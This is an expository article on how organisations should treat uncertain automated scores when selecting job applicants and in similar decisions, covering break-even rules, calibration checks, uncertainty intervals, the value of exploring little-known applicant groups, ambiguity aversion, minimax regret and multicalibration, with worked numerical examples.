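# Using Uncertain Scores to Choose People: Calibration, Intervals and Exploration in Hiring and Similar Decisions

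## Automated scores and the decisions they feed

An automated selection score is a number that a statistical model gives a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a job applicant would be hired if interviewed, whether a borrower would repay, or whether an audit would find unpaid tax. Organisations use these scores when far more people apply than staff can review closely. The score ranks the applicants, and a person or a fixed rule then decides how far down the ranking to go. Deciding whom to choose is a separate problem from building the score. Hiring is a clear example because interviews and their results (hire or no hire) are easy to count.

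### Where scores enter hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Each opening draws about 200 applicants, who submit résumés through an online portal. Recruiters, who never meet the applicants, use the résumés to decide whom to interview. The first interview tests job skills, often with a made-up business problem. Those who do well return to meet the people they would work under, and the hiring team then grades each candidate and votes on an offer. For every 1,000 applications, the company interviews 50 people and hires five.

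Employers can attach a score at any of these steps, but they mostly do it early. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from over 30 employers. Its *Key findings* chapter lists tools that score and rank CVs, and tools that score behavioural games, psychometric tests, written answers or interview transcripts. Some employers also open with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, which apply a fixed rule rather than a prediction. The ICO's main finding was that many of the employers probably rely on solely automated decisions somewhere in the process, in which case a low score ends the application without human review.

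Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary widely between surveys. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, while 54% had no AI anywhere in HR and no plans to add it in 2026. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members and found that 87% used AI in at least one part of recruitment. Part of the gap comes from the question asked, because a manager can use a chatbot in an organisation that has not adopted AI. SHRM's figure is probably the safer guide to what organisations do, but it doesn't measure how many use scoring, since SHRM lists writing job postings and scheduling interviews alongside résumé screening as the most common uses.

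These tools also vary in their output. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 résumés for 14 job roles through four large language models and asked for judgements in six forms, including a pass or fail, a numerical score, a rubric of separate qualifications and a comparison of two candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, and the comparisons changed with the order of the résumés. The model that Li and colleagues trained predicts the chance that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, whereas a language model's 7 out of 10 does not yet predict any particular outcome.

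The label "hired" means only that a candidate met the firm's own standard, however good or bad that standard is, and this limits everything built on the label. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small set of the workers hired, and among those they found noisy evidence that higher scores were associated with better ratings.

### When an interview pays for itself

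Suppose a firm gets 1,000 applicants in each hiring round and has 50 interview places. That is an ordinary number of applicants, equal to about four job adverts on the Greenhouse recruiting platform, where employers get around 254 applicants per advert, according to Fortune (2026). The firm interviews one applicant in 20, the same proportion as in the headline of The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). Greenhouse's own figure, reported in Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), is three in 100.

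The dollar amounts are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. An interview costs the firm $1,500, mostly in employees' time, and a filled vacancy is worth $15,000 to the firm. The firm has enough similar vacancies to hire everyone who passes, so each hire brings the full $15,000.

Let *p* be the probability that a candidate ends up hired if the firm interviews them. The firm pays the $1,500 either way and gains the $15,000 with probability *p*, so on average an interview brings in

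*p* × $15,000 − $1,500.

The expected value of an interview is above zero when *p*, the probability of a hire, is greater than 1,500 / 15,000, or 0.10. In general, an interview is worth holding when the probability of a hire exceeds the cost of the interview divided by the value of a hire. After that cost, interviewing a candidate at 0.20 gains the firm $1,500 on average, and interviewing one at 0.06 loses it $600. Li and colleagues write the same rule with the value of a hire set to 1, so the firm interviews whenever the score exceeds the cost.

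The hiring yield is the share of interviewed candidates who are hired. At the Fortune 500 company it was one in ten. With the example's prices, a firm breaks even at that yield, because 50 interviews cost $75,000 and five hires bring in $75,000. Each further hire from the same 50 interviews would add $15,000, and the firm wants a score to help it find those hires.

So far the rule treats each candidate alone, as if the firm could hold unlimited interviews. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applicants have a probability above 0.10, so that interviewing each of them would be profitable on average, but the firm can hold only 50 interviews. It does best to interview the 50 applicants with the highest probabilities, because replacing any of them with someone ranked lower loses money on average. If the 50th-best candidate has a probability of 0.20, interviewing an applicant at 0.15 instead would bring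 in $750 on average but give up $1,500.

The bar has therefore risen from 0.10 to 0.20. A place now costs $3,000, which is $1,500 for the interview plus the $1,500 gain that the firm forgoes by not giving the place to the 50th-best candidate, and $3,000 divided by $15,000 is 0.20. Li and colleagues allow for this by letting the cost in their rule vary with the number of interview slots. In a round with only 30 applicants above 0.10, the bar drops back to 0.10 and the firm should leave 20 places empty.

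Other selection problems have the same structure. Li and colleagues name promotion, credit scoring, loan approval, university admissions, investing and research funding. By the same calculation, a lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.90. A tax authority has a fixed number of auditors and wants to audit the returns most likely to justify the time spent on them. Admissions offices and grant agencies have a fixed number of seats or a fixed budget, like the firm with its 50 places. But they would struggle to put a dollar value on a good student or research project, and they may wait years to learn whether they chose well. In most of these settings, the chooser learns the outcomes only for the people it chose.

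### What a score of 0.20 means

The break-even rule needs a probability, and a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. A score is calibrated if about 20% of the candidates given a score of 20% succeed, and likewise at every other level. Formally, P(*Y* = 1 | score = *p*) = *p*, where *Y* is 1 for a hire and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model's scores are twice the true probabilities. The order of the candidates does not change, so the top 50 are still the right 50. But someone with a true chance of 0.08 would score 0.16, and in a thin round the firm would interview them and lose $300 on average. Calibration therefore matters more when the firm is deciding whether to interview someone at all than when it is filling a fixed number of places. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that gave every applicant the pool's average probability would be perfectly calibrated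 but could not rank them. Testing calibration requires a record of past scores and their outcomes.

Even a calibrated score of 0.20 is a point estimate, a single best guess of a candidate's probability that doesn't show how uncertain that guess is. An interval shows the uncertainty by giving a range of values that are plausible given the data, at a stated confidence level. With a sound method, 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time.

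### Two candidates at 0.20

Candidate A has a background the firm sees every year. It has interviewed 500 people much like her and hired 100 of them. Candidate B comes from a trade that rarely sends applicants, and the firm has interviewed 10 people much like him and hired two. Both get a score of 0.20. (Real models do not usually count matching cases like this, but they too have seen many examples of some kinds of applicant and few of others.)

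The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.24 for A and 0.06 to 0.51 for B. Interviewing people like B at $1,500 each may lose money on average, or about half of them may be hired. If one of the two past candidates like B who were hired had been rejected, B's score would be 0.10, which is break-even. One fewer hire among the 500 would have lowered A's score by 0.002.

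These figures involve two kinds of uncertainty. Outcome uncertainty is the chance that remains in one person's result even when the true probability is known. If the firm knew that the true probability was exactly 0.20 for both candidates, it still could not predict how either interview would end, because on average four out of five such interviews lose $1,500 and one gains $13,500. Estimation uncertainty is ignorance of the true probability itself. A and B have practically the same outcome uncertainty, but B has far more estimation uncertainty.

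For a yes-or-no result the two add up exactly. Treating the unknown *p* as a quantity with a spread of plausible values,

Var(*Y*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*),

where the first term on the right is outcome uncertainty and the second is estimation uncertainty. If 0.20 is the right best guess for both candidates, the left side is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for both. When everything the firm knows comes from *n* similar cases, Var(*p*) is about 0.16 / (*n* + 1). That makes 0.0003 for A and 0.0145 for B, or 0.2% of the total for A and 9% for B.

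Even with B, nearly all the uncertainty about a single interview is due to chance, and the total uncertainty is the same as with A. The difference shows up over many interviews. A hundred interviews with people like A would lead to about 20 hires, give or take eight or so. A hundred with people like B could lead to 10 or 40, and either result would be consistent with what the firm has seen so far, because an error in the estimate would affect all hundred interviews.

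Researchers in machine learning call outcome uncertainty "aleatoric" and estimation uncertainty "epistemic". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the distinction and surveys attempts to formalize it. On the usual account, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) follows in discussing employment, more knowledge can reduce or even eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatoric uncertainty always remains.

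That is true for a fixed set of facts about each applicant, but a firm can collect more facts. Suppose it gives everyone like A a short work test that splits them into two halves, one with a probability of 0.35 and the other with 0.05. The group still averages 0.20, but the average of *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.16 to about 0.14 because some of what looked like luck was missing information. The firm can now interview only the better half, at an average gain of $3,750 each instead of $1,500. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) takes the more careful position that whether uncertainty is reducible "depends heavily on what is defined as knowledge".

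A firm can still use the distinction to decide where to spend its effort. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating both kinds of uncertainty together, recommends collecting more past cases when estimation uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each case when outcome uncertainty dominates. In the figures above, outcome uncertainty dominates even for B, so a better test would help the firm more than more past cases would. If the firm is going to pay for some interviews anyway, though, the paper also recommends ranking cases by estimation uncertainty to decide which results are worth paying for. By that measure, the firm would learn much more from interviewing B than from interviewing A.

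Suppose candidates A and B are competing for the last of 50 places on the shortlist. Both have a score of 0.20, both clear break-even, and each interview is worth $1,500 on average. The break-even rule cannot separate them because it uses only *p*. Before choosing at random, the firm might ask whether two hires in ten is good evidence for 0.20, when most applicants have a much lower chance, and whether it should count what it would learn from B's interview about the next round's applicants. Lenders, auditors and admissions offices face the same tie and must also work out what a decision needs beyond the score.

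## When uncertainty about a probability should change the choice

Candidates A and B both have a score of 0.20, but A's is based on 500 past interviews and B's on ten. If the firm has one interview to give and the result won't affect later decisions, it has no reason to prefer either candidate.

### One interview

The expected value of an interview, *p* × $15,000 − $1,500, depends on the candidate's true probability *p*. The firm doesn't know *p*, so it has to average over the values *p* might take. The formula is a straight line in *p*, which means that

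E[*p* × $15,000 − $1,500] = E[*p*] × $15,000 − $1,500.

E[*p*] is 0.20 for both candidates, so both interviews are worth $1,500. The width of the interval has dropped out.

Disliking risk doesn't change this. If a cautious firm gives a loss of $1,500 a heavy weight *L* and a gain of $13,500 a weight *W*, the interview is worth E[*p*] × *W* + (1 − E[*p*]) × *L*, which still depends on the candidate only through the average, E[*p*]. Similarly, a bet on a single toss is worth the same with a fair coin as with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

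This is a serious objection to showing intervals beside scores. A firm that marks B down for his wide interval will sometimes choose A at 0.20 over B at 0.21, which loses it $150 on average each time compared with using the scores alone.

Calibration theory has a general version of this result. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, explained in a 2024 blog post that someone who receives a calibrated probability and knows nothing else about the case can't do better than to act as if the probability were true. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, showed that a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively needs to know only whether the probability of illness is above or below a threshold.

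The proof applies when the firm makes a single choice it can't undo, can't learn more beforehand, and every hire is worth the same. It also assumes that 0.20 is the correct average given what the firm knows. Most hiring violates at least one of these conditions.

### When more choices will follow

Suppose B's rival for the last place is candidate C, whose background the firm knows leads to a hire 22% of the time. Interviewing B instead of C costs the firm 0.02 hires on average, or $300. But the result of B's interview will change the firm's estimate for the next applicant from his trade. A hire would raise the record to three in 11, or 0.273, and a rejection would lower it to two in 11, or 0.182.

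After a rejection, which has a probability of 0.80, the firm goes back to candidates like C and has lost its $300. After a hire, it switches to B's trade and expects 0.273 hires from each later place instead of 0.22. The average gain per future place is therefore

0.20 × (0.273 − 0.22) = 0.0105 hires,

or about $158. One future place doesn't repay the 0.02, but two just do, with 0.021. If the firm expects to fill 20 more places that could go to people from B's trade, a $300 sacrifice buys an average gain of about $3,200, and somewhat more if the firm keeps adjusting as results come in.

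The same trial with A would be a waste, because one more hire would only move A's record from 0.20 to 0.2016 (101 in 501), and the firm would still prefer C. It would take 13 hires in a row to change the firm's choice.

If B's rival has an estimate of 0.20 instead of 0.22, trying B doesn't lower the estimated chance of success for the current place, and the gain per future place is 0.20 × (0.273 − 0.20) = 0.0145. This equals B's estimation uncertainty, the Var(*p*) of the previous section. For any yes-or-no result, the chance of a success times the rise in the estimate after a success is exactly Var(*p*). So when A and B are tied, B is the better choice as soon as the firm expects one more applicant like him.

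The gain depends on whether the firm can use what it learns. More people from B's trade must apply, their chances must resemble his, and his result must arrive before the next decision. A firm that fills all 50 places at once learns nothing in time for that round. The section on choosing candidates in order to learn covers how often a firm should make such choices, and by what rule.

### When the firm can undo the choice

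*Hiring Risky Workers* (Lazear, 1998) gives a reason to hire uncertain candidates that doesn't depend on later applicants. An employer can keep a recruit who turns out well and dismiss one who turns out badly, so a wide spread of possible outcomes can be valuable, as it is for a financial option.

Suppose a safe recruit is worth $15,000 a year to the firm after pay, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth $35,000 a year or to lose the firm $5,000 a year. Both average $15,000 in the first year. The firm then keeps the risky recruit if they are good and otherwise replaces them with a safe one, so the second year is worth $25,000 on average. The option to replace the recruit is therefore worth $10,000. Dismissal costs reduce that value, and if they exceed $20,000, the firm would rather keep even a bad recruit and the option is worth nothing.

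Lazear's argument for hiring risky workers depends on two conditions. The firm that hires a worker first needs some advantage over other firms, such as private knowledge of how good the worker is or a cost to the worker of moving. Otherwise, rivals bid up the good recruits' pay until the gain is gone. Part of the risk must also concern how well the worker suits this particular firm, since general ability is worth as much elsewhere. Wages also adjust until the marginal firm is indifferent between risky and safe workers. The argument is theoretical, and it has little force where firing is slow or costly.

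Uncertainty also affects what a score should predict. An interview is a short trial that the firm can end at no further cost. If two candidates have the same expected quality, and it is below the hiring bar, the one with the wider range of possible quality is more likely to clear the bar. A score trained to predict who gets hired already accounts for this, because it estimates the chance of clearing the bar. But a firm that ranks applicants by predicted average job performance will undervalue the unpredictable ones.

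### When the firm can find out more first

Suppose a partner firm with the same hiring standard has interviewed thousands of people from both candidates' backgrounds. If the hiring firm could learn B's true probability from those records before filling the last interview place, it would interview B when that probability was above 0.20 and otherwise interview a rival at 0.20. If the ten past cases are all the firm knows about B's trade, the records are worth 0.048 hires on average, or about $725. The same information about A is worth about $107. At a price of $400, the firm should buy the records for B's background but not for A's, although the two candidates have the same score.

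That information is worth something follows from a general theorem. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and Ramsey, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that appeared 60 years after his death, had already proved that free information pays in expectation. Write *e* for each thing the chooser might find out and *Uᵢ* for the value of option *i*. Then

Σₑ P(*e*) × maxᵢ E[*Uᵢ* | *e*] ≥ maxᵢ Σₑ P(*e*) × E[*Uᵢ* | *e*] = maxᵢ E[*Uᵢ*].

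On the left, the chooser picks the best option for each finding, and on the right they pick one option for all findings. The chooser can't do worse by picking separately, because they can still pick the same option every time. They do strictly better if some finding would change the choice.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and traces the problem to the proof's assumptions, one of which is that gathering information doesn't change what is being investigated. If a firm rings B's current employer for a reference, B may lose his job or withdraw, and then the information wasn't free. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, discusses the apparent conflict between using all the evidence and anti-discrimination rules that keep an applicant's sex out of the decision. Such a rule may make the employer's predictions less accurate,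 but the reasons for having it lie outside the theorem.

### When hires are not all worth the same

The firm in the example can hire everyone who passes, each worth $15,000. Suppose instead it has two vacancies and interviews ten people, either all like A or all like B. Both groups produce two passes on average, but ten people like A fill about 1.51 of the two vacancies and ten like B about 1.33, a difference worth about $2,700. The B group fills fewer because the firm passes more people than it can hire if B's trade turns out to be excellent, and is left with empty vacancies if it turns out to be poor.

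A firm that needs a minimum number of hires should instead favor people like B. If it can open a new office only with at least five hires from the ten interviews, its chance of opening is 3% if it interviews people like A and 9% if it interviews people like B.

These differences arise because any error about B's trade affects all ten interviews. Ten people from ten different little-known trades, with unrelated errors, would produce the same spread of hires as ten people whose chance was known to be exactly 0.20. A model's scores often share errors, because a model that scores one former job title too high does so for everyone who held it.

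Shared errors don't matter when each hire is worth the same, because only the average number of hires counts. If each extra hire is worth less than the last, a firm has a reason to mix people like A with people like B. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares this to an investor's portfolio. A planner who works with averages puts everyone on the better option when only total welfare counts, but may split them when gains have diminishing value.

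### When 0.20 is not the average

The average of 0.20 assumed for B is doubtful. The firm saw two hires in ten, but it also knows that most applicants have a much lower chance, and an estimate using both facts would be below 0.20. Pulling a noisy estimate toward the group average is called shrinkage, and the section on comparing candidates works through it. If the corrected figure were 0.12, trying B in place of C would cost $1,500 instead of $300. Uncertainty probably changes choices most often in this way, by changing the estimated average.

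A calibrated score can still hide differences between applicants. Suppose that 100 applicants score 0.20, of whom 80 have backgrounds like A's and a true rate of 0.22, and 20 have backgrounds like B's and a true rate of 0.12. Their overall rate is 0.20, so the score is calibrated, but the firm should prefer A. Hullman notes that two calibrated models can give the same person different probabilities. She adds that the result about acting on calibrated scores doesn't apply when the person deciding has information the model lacked, as a recruiter who has just spoken to B might.

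### Keynes and the weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes considered choices like the one between candidates A and B. He distinguished the probability that evidence gives a conclusion from the weight of that evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. He asked whether someone choosing between two equal probabilities should prefer the one based on more evidence, and found the question perplexing.

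Karl Popper turned the distinction into a paradox about "ideal evidence". The probability of heads is one half before anyone tosses a coin, and it is still one half after a million tosses, half of them heads. If evidence is relevant only when it changes a probability, the million tosses were irrelevant, which is absurd. Popper concluded that a single number can't represent what someone knows. O'Donnell replied in *Keynes's Weight of Argument and Popper's Paradox of Ideal Evidence* that a small addition to Keynes's definition of irrelevance removes the paradox.

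The most useful reply for a selector is in Skyrms (1977), *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*. A probability is resilient if it would change little when further facts came in. One measure of resilience is 1 minus the largest shift that any of the facts under consideration would cause. For one more interview result, A's 0.20 has a resilience of 0.998 and B's 0.20 has a resilience of 0.927. The tosses left the probability of heads unchanged but made it much more resilient. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defends another measure, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, that uses the imprecision of a probability to measure weight. On that measure a wider interval means less weight, and B's interval is about six times as wide as A's.

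None of this makes A a better choice for a single interview. Weight and resilience determine how far the next result could move the estimate, and so how useful a trial or a partner's records might be. On the Bayesian view, which represents all uncertainty with probabilities and chooses by comparing averages, that answers Keynes's question. Low weight is a reason to gather more evidence when it is easy to get, but it is never in itself a reason to turn someone down.

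### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people do avoid options whose probabilities rest on little evidence. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. One holds exactly 50 of each color, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Most people he asked preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because they imply that red and black each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to one.

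Ellsberg called the missing quality ambiguity, and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. When all the information comes from samples, ambiguity may simply fall as the sample grows, which would make B more ambiguous than A. Letting people first draw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn made them only slightly more willing to bet on it. His evidence came from informal questioning, but some of the people who stood by their choices on reflection were experts, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms the choices violate.

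In a common formal model of this attitude, the decision-maker judges each option by the least favourable probability that remains plausible. B's interval runs from 0.06 to 0.51, so a firm that followed this model would treat his chance as 0.06. It would choose someone with a known chance of 0.11 over him and give up $1,350 on average. It would also never interview anyone from his trade, so the interval would never narrow.

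Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give the Bayesian reply. They argue that choices which look reasonable one at a time become embarrassing once information arrives in stages. In one example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A person who judges each bet by its worst case prefers "red or yellow", which wins two times in three, to "black or yellow", which might win only one time in three. Now suppose yellow wins either way, and she learns whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between red and black. If it isn't yellow, black has a chance of at least one third and red might have none, so she switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow", the bet she liked less. If she foresees this, she will pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

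A hiring team with this attitude might refuse to look at a free reference. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also construct cases where such a person picks an option that pays less whatever happens, or lets money already spent affect the next choice. In their view, people make the Ellsberg choices because they apply a sensible habit where it doesn't fit. When someone else sets the odds, an unknown urn may be rigged against the person choosing. Similarly, an applicant who leaves out his exam results may have a reason. A firm that marks him down for the omission is correcting its estimate of his average, which the Bayesian approach allows.

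An older reply, from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, is that a coin toss removes the ambiguity. Someone who bets on the unknown urn and lets a fair coin choose the colour wins with probability one half, whatever the mixture. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people accept this. Their known urn paid off 49% of the time, so the coin bet was strictly better. When the experimenters offered the coin as an option, 37% of participants still chose the known urn, compared with 23% after two short videos about the coin bet. When the coin wasn't on offer, the share choosing the known urn rose from 45% to 58% after similar videos, though with about 55 people in each group, that rise could be chance. But the results don't suggest that aversion to ambiguity goes away once people understand the problem. It seems weaker when people have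 a good way to hedge, as a firm with many places to fill always does.

### Minimax regret

Manski starts from the case where the chooser has no credible way to average over the possibilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved, and he recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Take a block of places that can go to people like A, at a known 0.20, or people like B, somewhere between 0.06 and 0.51. If every place goes to A and B's true chance is 0.51, the firm forgoes $4,650 per place. If every place goes to B and his true chance is 0.06, it forgoes $2,100. Manski's formula sets B's share so that the two regrets are equal:

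(0.51 − 0.20) / [(0.51 − 0.20) + (0.20 − 0.06)] = 0.69.

If 69% of the places go to people like B, the regret is at most about $1,450 per place. When the alternative is C, at 0.22, the share is 64%, but a firm that used only averages and ignored learning would give people like B no places.

The calculation treats the ends of a 95% interval as hard limits, which they aren't. An 80% interval for B runs from about 0.09 to 0.40 and would cut his share against A from 69% to 64%. A more careful version considers every true rate and every sample the firm might have seen. Manski shows that the expected regret at a given true rate is the chance of choosing wrongly times the loss from doing so. Suppose a firm has places to spare in a round and interviews people from a trade only if it hired more than one in ten of those it saw before. If the trade's true rate is 0.20 and the firm has seen ten people,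 it wrongly turns the trade away 38% of the time, for an expected regret of $564 per candidate. With 500 past cases it almost never makes that mistake. If the firm also accepts trades with exactly one hire in ten, its worst expected regret over all true rates falls from about $570 to $300. This approach therefore gives little-known trades more of a chance than a strict reading of their record would, because an interview costs little compared with what a hire is worth.

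The criterion has weaknesses too. As Ellsberg noted, it violates Savage's requirement of a consistent ordering, so adding a third type of candidate can reverse the preference between two others. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, proved that when the data leave enough undetermined, infinitely many rules minimise the maximum regret and all of them sometimes choose at random. Choosing by the worst case does worse in the problems they study, because by that criterion ignoring the data is an optimal policy.

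Splitting places between types also gives people with equal claims different results. Manski reports that economists readily accept this for investments but find it controversial for people. He answers that everyone had the same chance beforehand, though he grants that they don't end up equal. He also recommends recalculating the split in each round as results come in, so that the firm learns from a split it already had reason to make and asks nobody to give something up for later applicants. By contrast, when the firm interviews B ahead of C, it gives up $300 for the sake of later rounds, and C loses an interview.

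## Checking whether a score can be read as a probability

The break-even rule, the value of trying candidate B and Manski's split between A and B all use the score as the probability of a hire. That is safe only if the firm hires about 20% of the people who score 0.20, which it can check if it has kept its interview results.

### Comparing predicted with actual hires

The firm first decides which outcome the score should predict, here a hire after an interview. A model that predicts offers would overestimate the chance of a hire, because some candidates decline. The firm then needs past candidates whose results were not used to train the model, since a model fits its training data better than it predicts new cases. Applicants who were never interviewed have no result, a problem the next section discusses.

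Suppose the firm applies a new score to the 1,000 people it interviewed in its last 20 rounds, whom recruiters chose without using the score. The firm sorts these people into bands by score, adds up the scores in each band to get the predicted number of hires, and compares that with the actual number.

| Score | People interviewed | Predicted hires | Actual hires | Actual rate | 95% interval for the rate |
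|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 350 | 7 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 200 | 14 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 200 | 24 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Above 0.25 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.54 |

In every band the average score lies inside the Wilson interval, so we can't conclude from this record that the score is wrong. One average outside its interval would have been only weak evidence, because with five 95% intervals this happens at least once about 23% of the time even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

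Errors matter most in the 0.10 to 0.15 band, just above break-even. The average score there is 0.12, which implies a gain of $300 per interview, but a true rate of 0.08 would mean a loss of $300, and both rates are within the interval. An error of the same size in the top band would be harmless, since people with a true chance of 0.36 are as clearly worth interviewing as people at 0.40. The firm should therefore focus on the bands where a small error would change a decision. But estimating a rate near 0.10 to within 0.02 takes about 860 interviews in that band alone. In a round with enough strong applicants to fill all 50 places, the cutoff rises to 0.20, and the firm should check the scores near 0.20 most carefully instead.

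The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and actual rate, weighted by the number of people in each band. Here it is (1 + 2 + 8) / 1,000, or 0.011. With so few people per band, a perfectly calibrated score would show an error of about 0.016 on average by chance, so 0.011 doesn't indicate a fault. The error also doesn't show where the gap lies, and nearly all of it is next to the cut-off.

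The result depends on the bands too. Most models give almost every candidate a slightly different score. Without bands, each score has only one result, a hire or a rejection, so even a perfect model looks badly wrong. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no sample size fixes this for a measure meant to protect every possible decision-maker who acts on the exact score. Wide bands hide errors and narrow ones add noise, and these two problems balance when the number of equal bands is roughly the cube root of the number of cases, or about ten for 1,000 interviews. The rule leaves out constants, so it is only a rough guide.

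If the scores turn out wrong, the firm can replace each one with the actual rate of its band. In the table, everyone between 0.05 and 0.15 would get a score of 0.08. Isotonic regression does this with bands it finds in the data, and never reverses the order of two candidates. Platt scaling, another common method, fits a smooth S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the error that remains after isotonic regression, and constructs a case where Platt scaling leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

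### A calibrated score that cannot rank

Suppose a model gives every applicant 0.10. Over the 1,000 past interviews it predicts 100 hires, and the firm made 100, so the model does better on this test than the score in the table, which predicted 105. But because every applicant has the same score, the firm would have to choose its 50 interviewees at random, and it would hire about five people and break even. With the score in the table, it could interview people like the 50 in the top band, hire about 20 and gain $225,000.

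The firm therefore also has to check how far the actual rates differ between bands. In the table they run from 0.02 to 0.40. A common measure that rewards both calibration and this spread is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a hire as 1 and a rejection as 0. It is 0.090 for the constant model and about 0.082 for the score in the table. This small difference doesn't reflect the $225,000 gain, because the measure averages over all 1,000 people and the firm's profit comes from the top 50.

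### A calibrated score that misleads about a group

The scores in the table look most accurate for the 200 people who scored around 0.20, with 40 hires predicted and 40 made. Suppose 150 of them came from the same industry and 50 were changing careers. The firm hired 36 of the 150, or 24%, and four of the 50, or 8%. The overall rate hides this difference, as it did in the earlier mix of people like A and B. The firm gained an average of $2,100 per interview with people from the industry, but lost an average of $300 per interview with career changers, or $15,000 across all 50.

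The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. The interval for career changers runs from 0.03 to 0.19, which excludes 0.20 but not break-even. If the two groups had the same true rate, a difference this large would arise by chance 1% to 2% of the time. A firm that compared 20 unrelated pairs of groups would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one such difference even if no true differences existed. It should choose which groups to compare before looking at the data, or confirm the finding on later rounds. Where the groups are defined by sex or race, the law also limits how the firm may use the result.

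Checking a few obvious groups may still not be enough. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying. The score is right for the community on average, but it shuts out the members who would repay. The hiring firm would make the same mistake if it corrected every career changer's score to 0.08. Suppose ten of the 50 career changers hold a professional certificate, and the firm hired three of those ten but only one of the other 40. Using the corrected score, the firm would turn away certificate holders even though it had hired 30% of them in the past.

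Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a remedy, multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. For each group *S* and each score *v*, the average true probability among members of *S* who score *v* must lie within a tolerance α of *v*, apart from a small fraction of the group. The groups may overlap, and the collection can include every group defined by a simple rule, such as any combination of four facts about an applicant. The algorithm starts with any score, searches for a group and a score level where the average is off, shifts those people's scores, and repeats until it finds no more errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this reduces accuracy very little, if at all, because the average squared error rises by less than 6α. The error often falls.

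The price is data. Their algorithm needs a number of past cases in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the share of applicants in the smallest group. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the requirement, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how far better methods can reduce this, using the average error rather than the tolerance at every score. For an average error of ε, the requirement grows like 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for calibration over the whole pool. At an error of 0.05 that is about 8,000 cases against 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. The firm would collect 400 interviews in eight rounds and 8,000 in 160. Overall calibration is so cheap because the useless model that gives everyone the average already satisfies it. If the firm cares about only a handful of fixed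 groups, the requirement falls back to 1/ε².

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that, for some collections of groups, measuring how far an existing score is from multicalibration is computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated score. An employer that buys its score and has enough of its own results may therefore do better to correct the score than to try to certify it. A stricter version of multicalibration, which lets the worst group differ from one score level to the next, is easier to measure.

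Extra processing to calibrate scores within groups may often be unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and found that those already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. Because this is only a tendency across public datasets, a firm whose scores are calibrated overall should still check the groups that matter to it.

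### Judging calibration by the decisions it supports

Some errors in a score don't change any decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain on days when the true rate is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The average error is 0.2, which is large, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast reaches 50% makes the same choices they would make if they knew the true rates.

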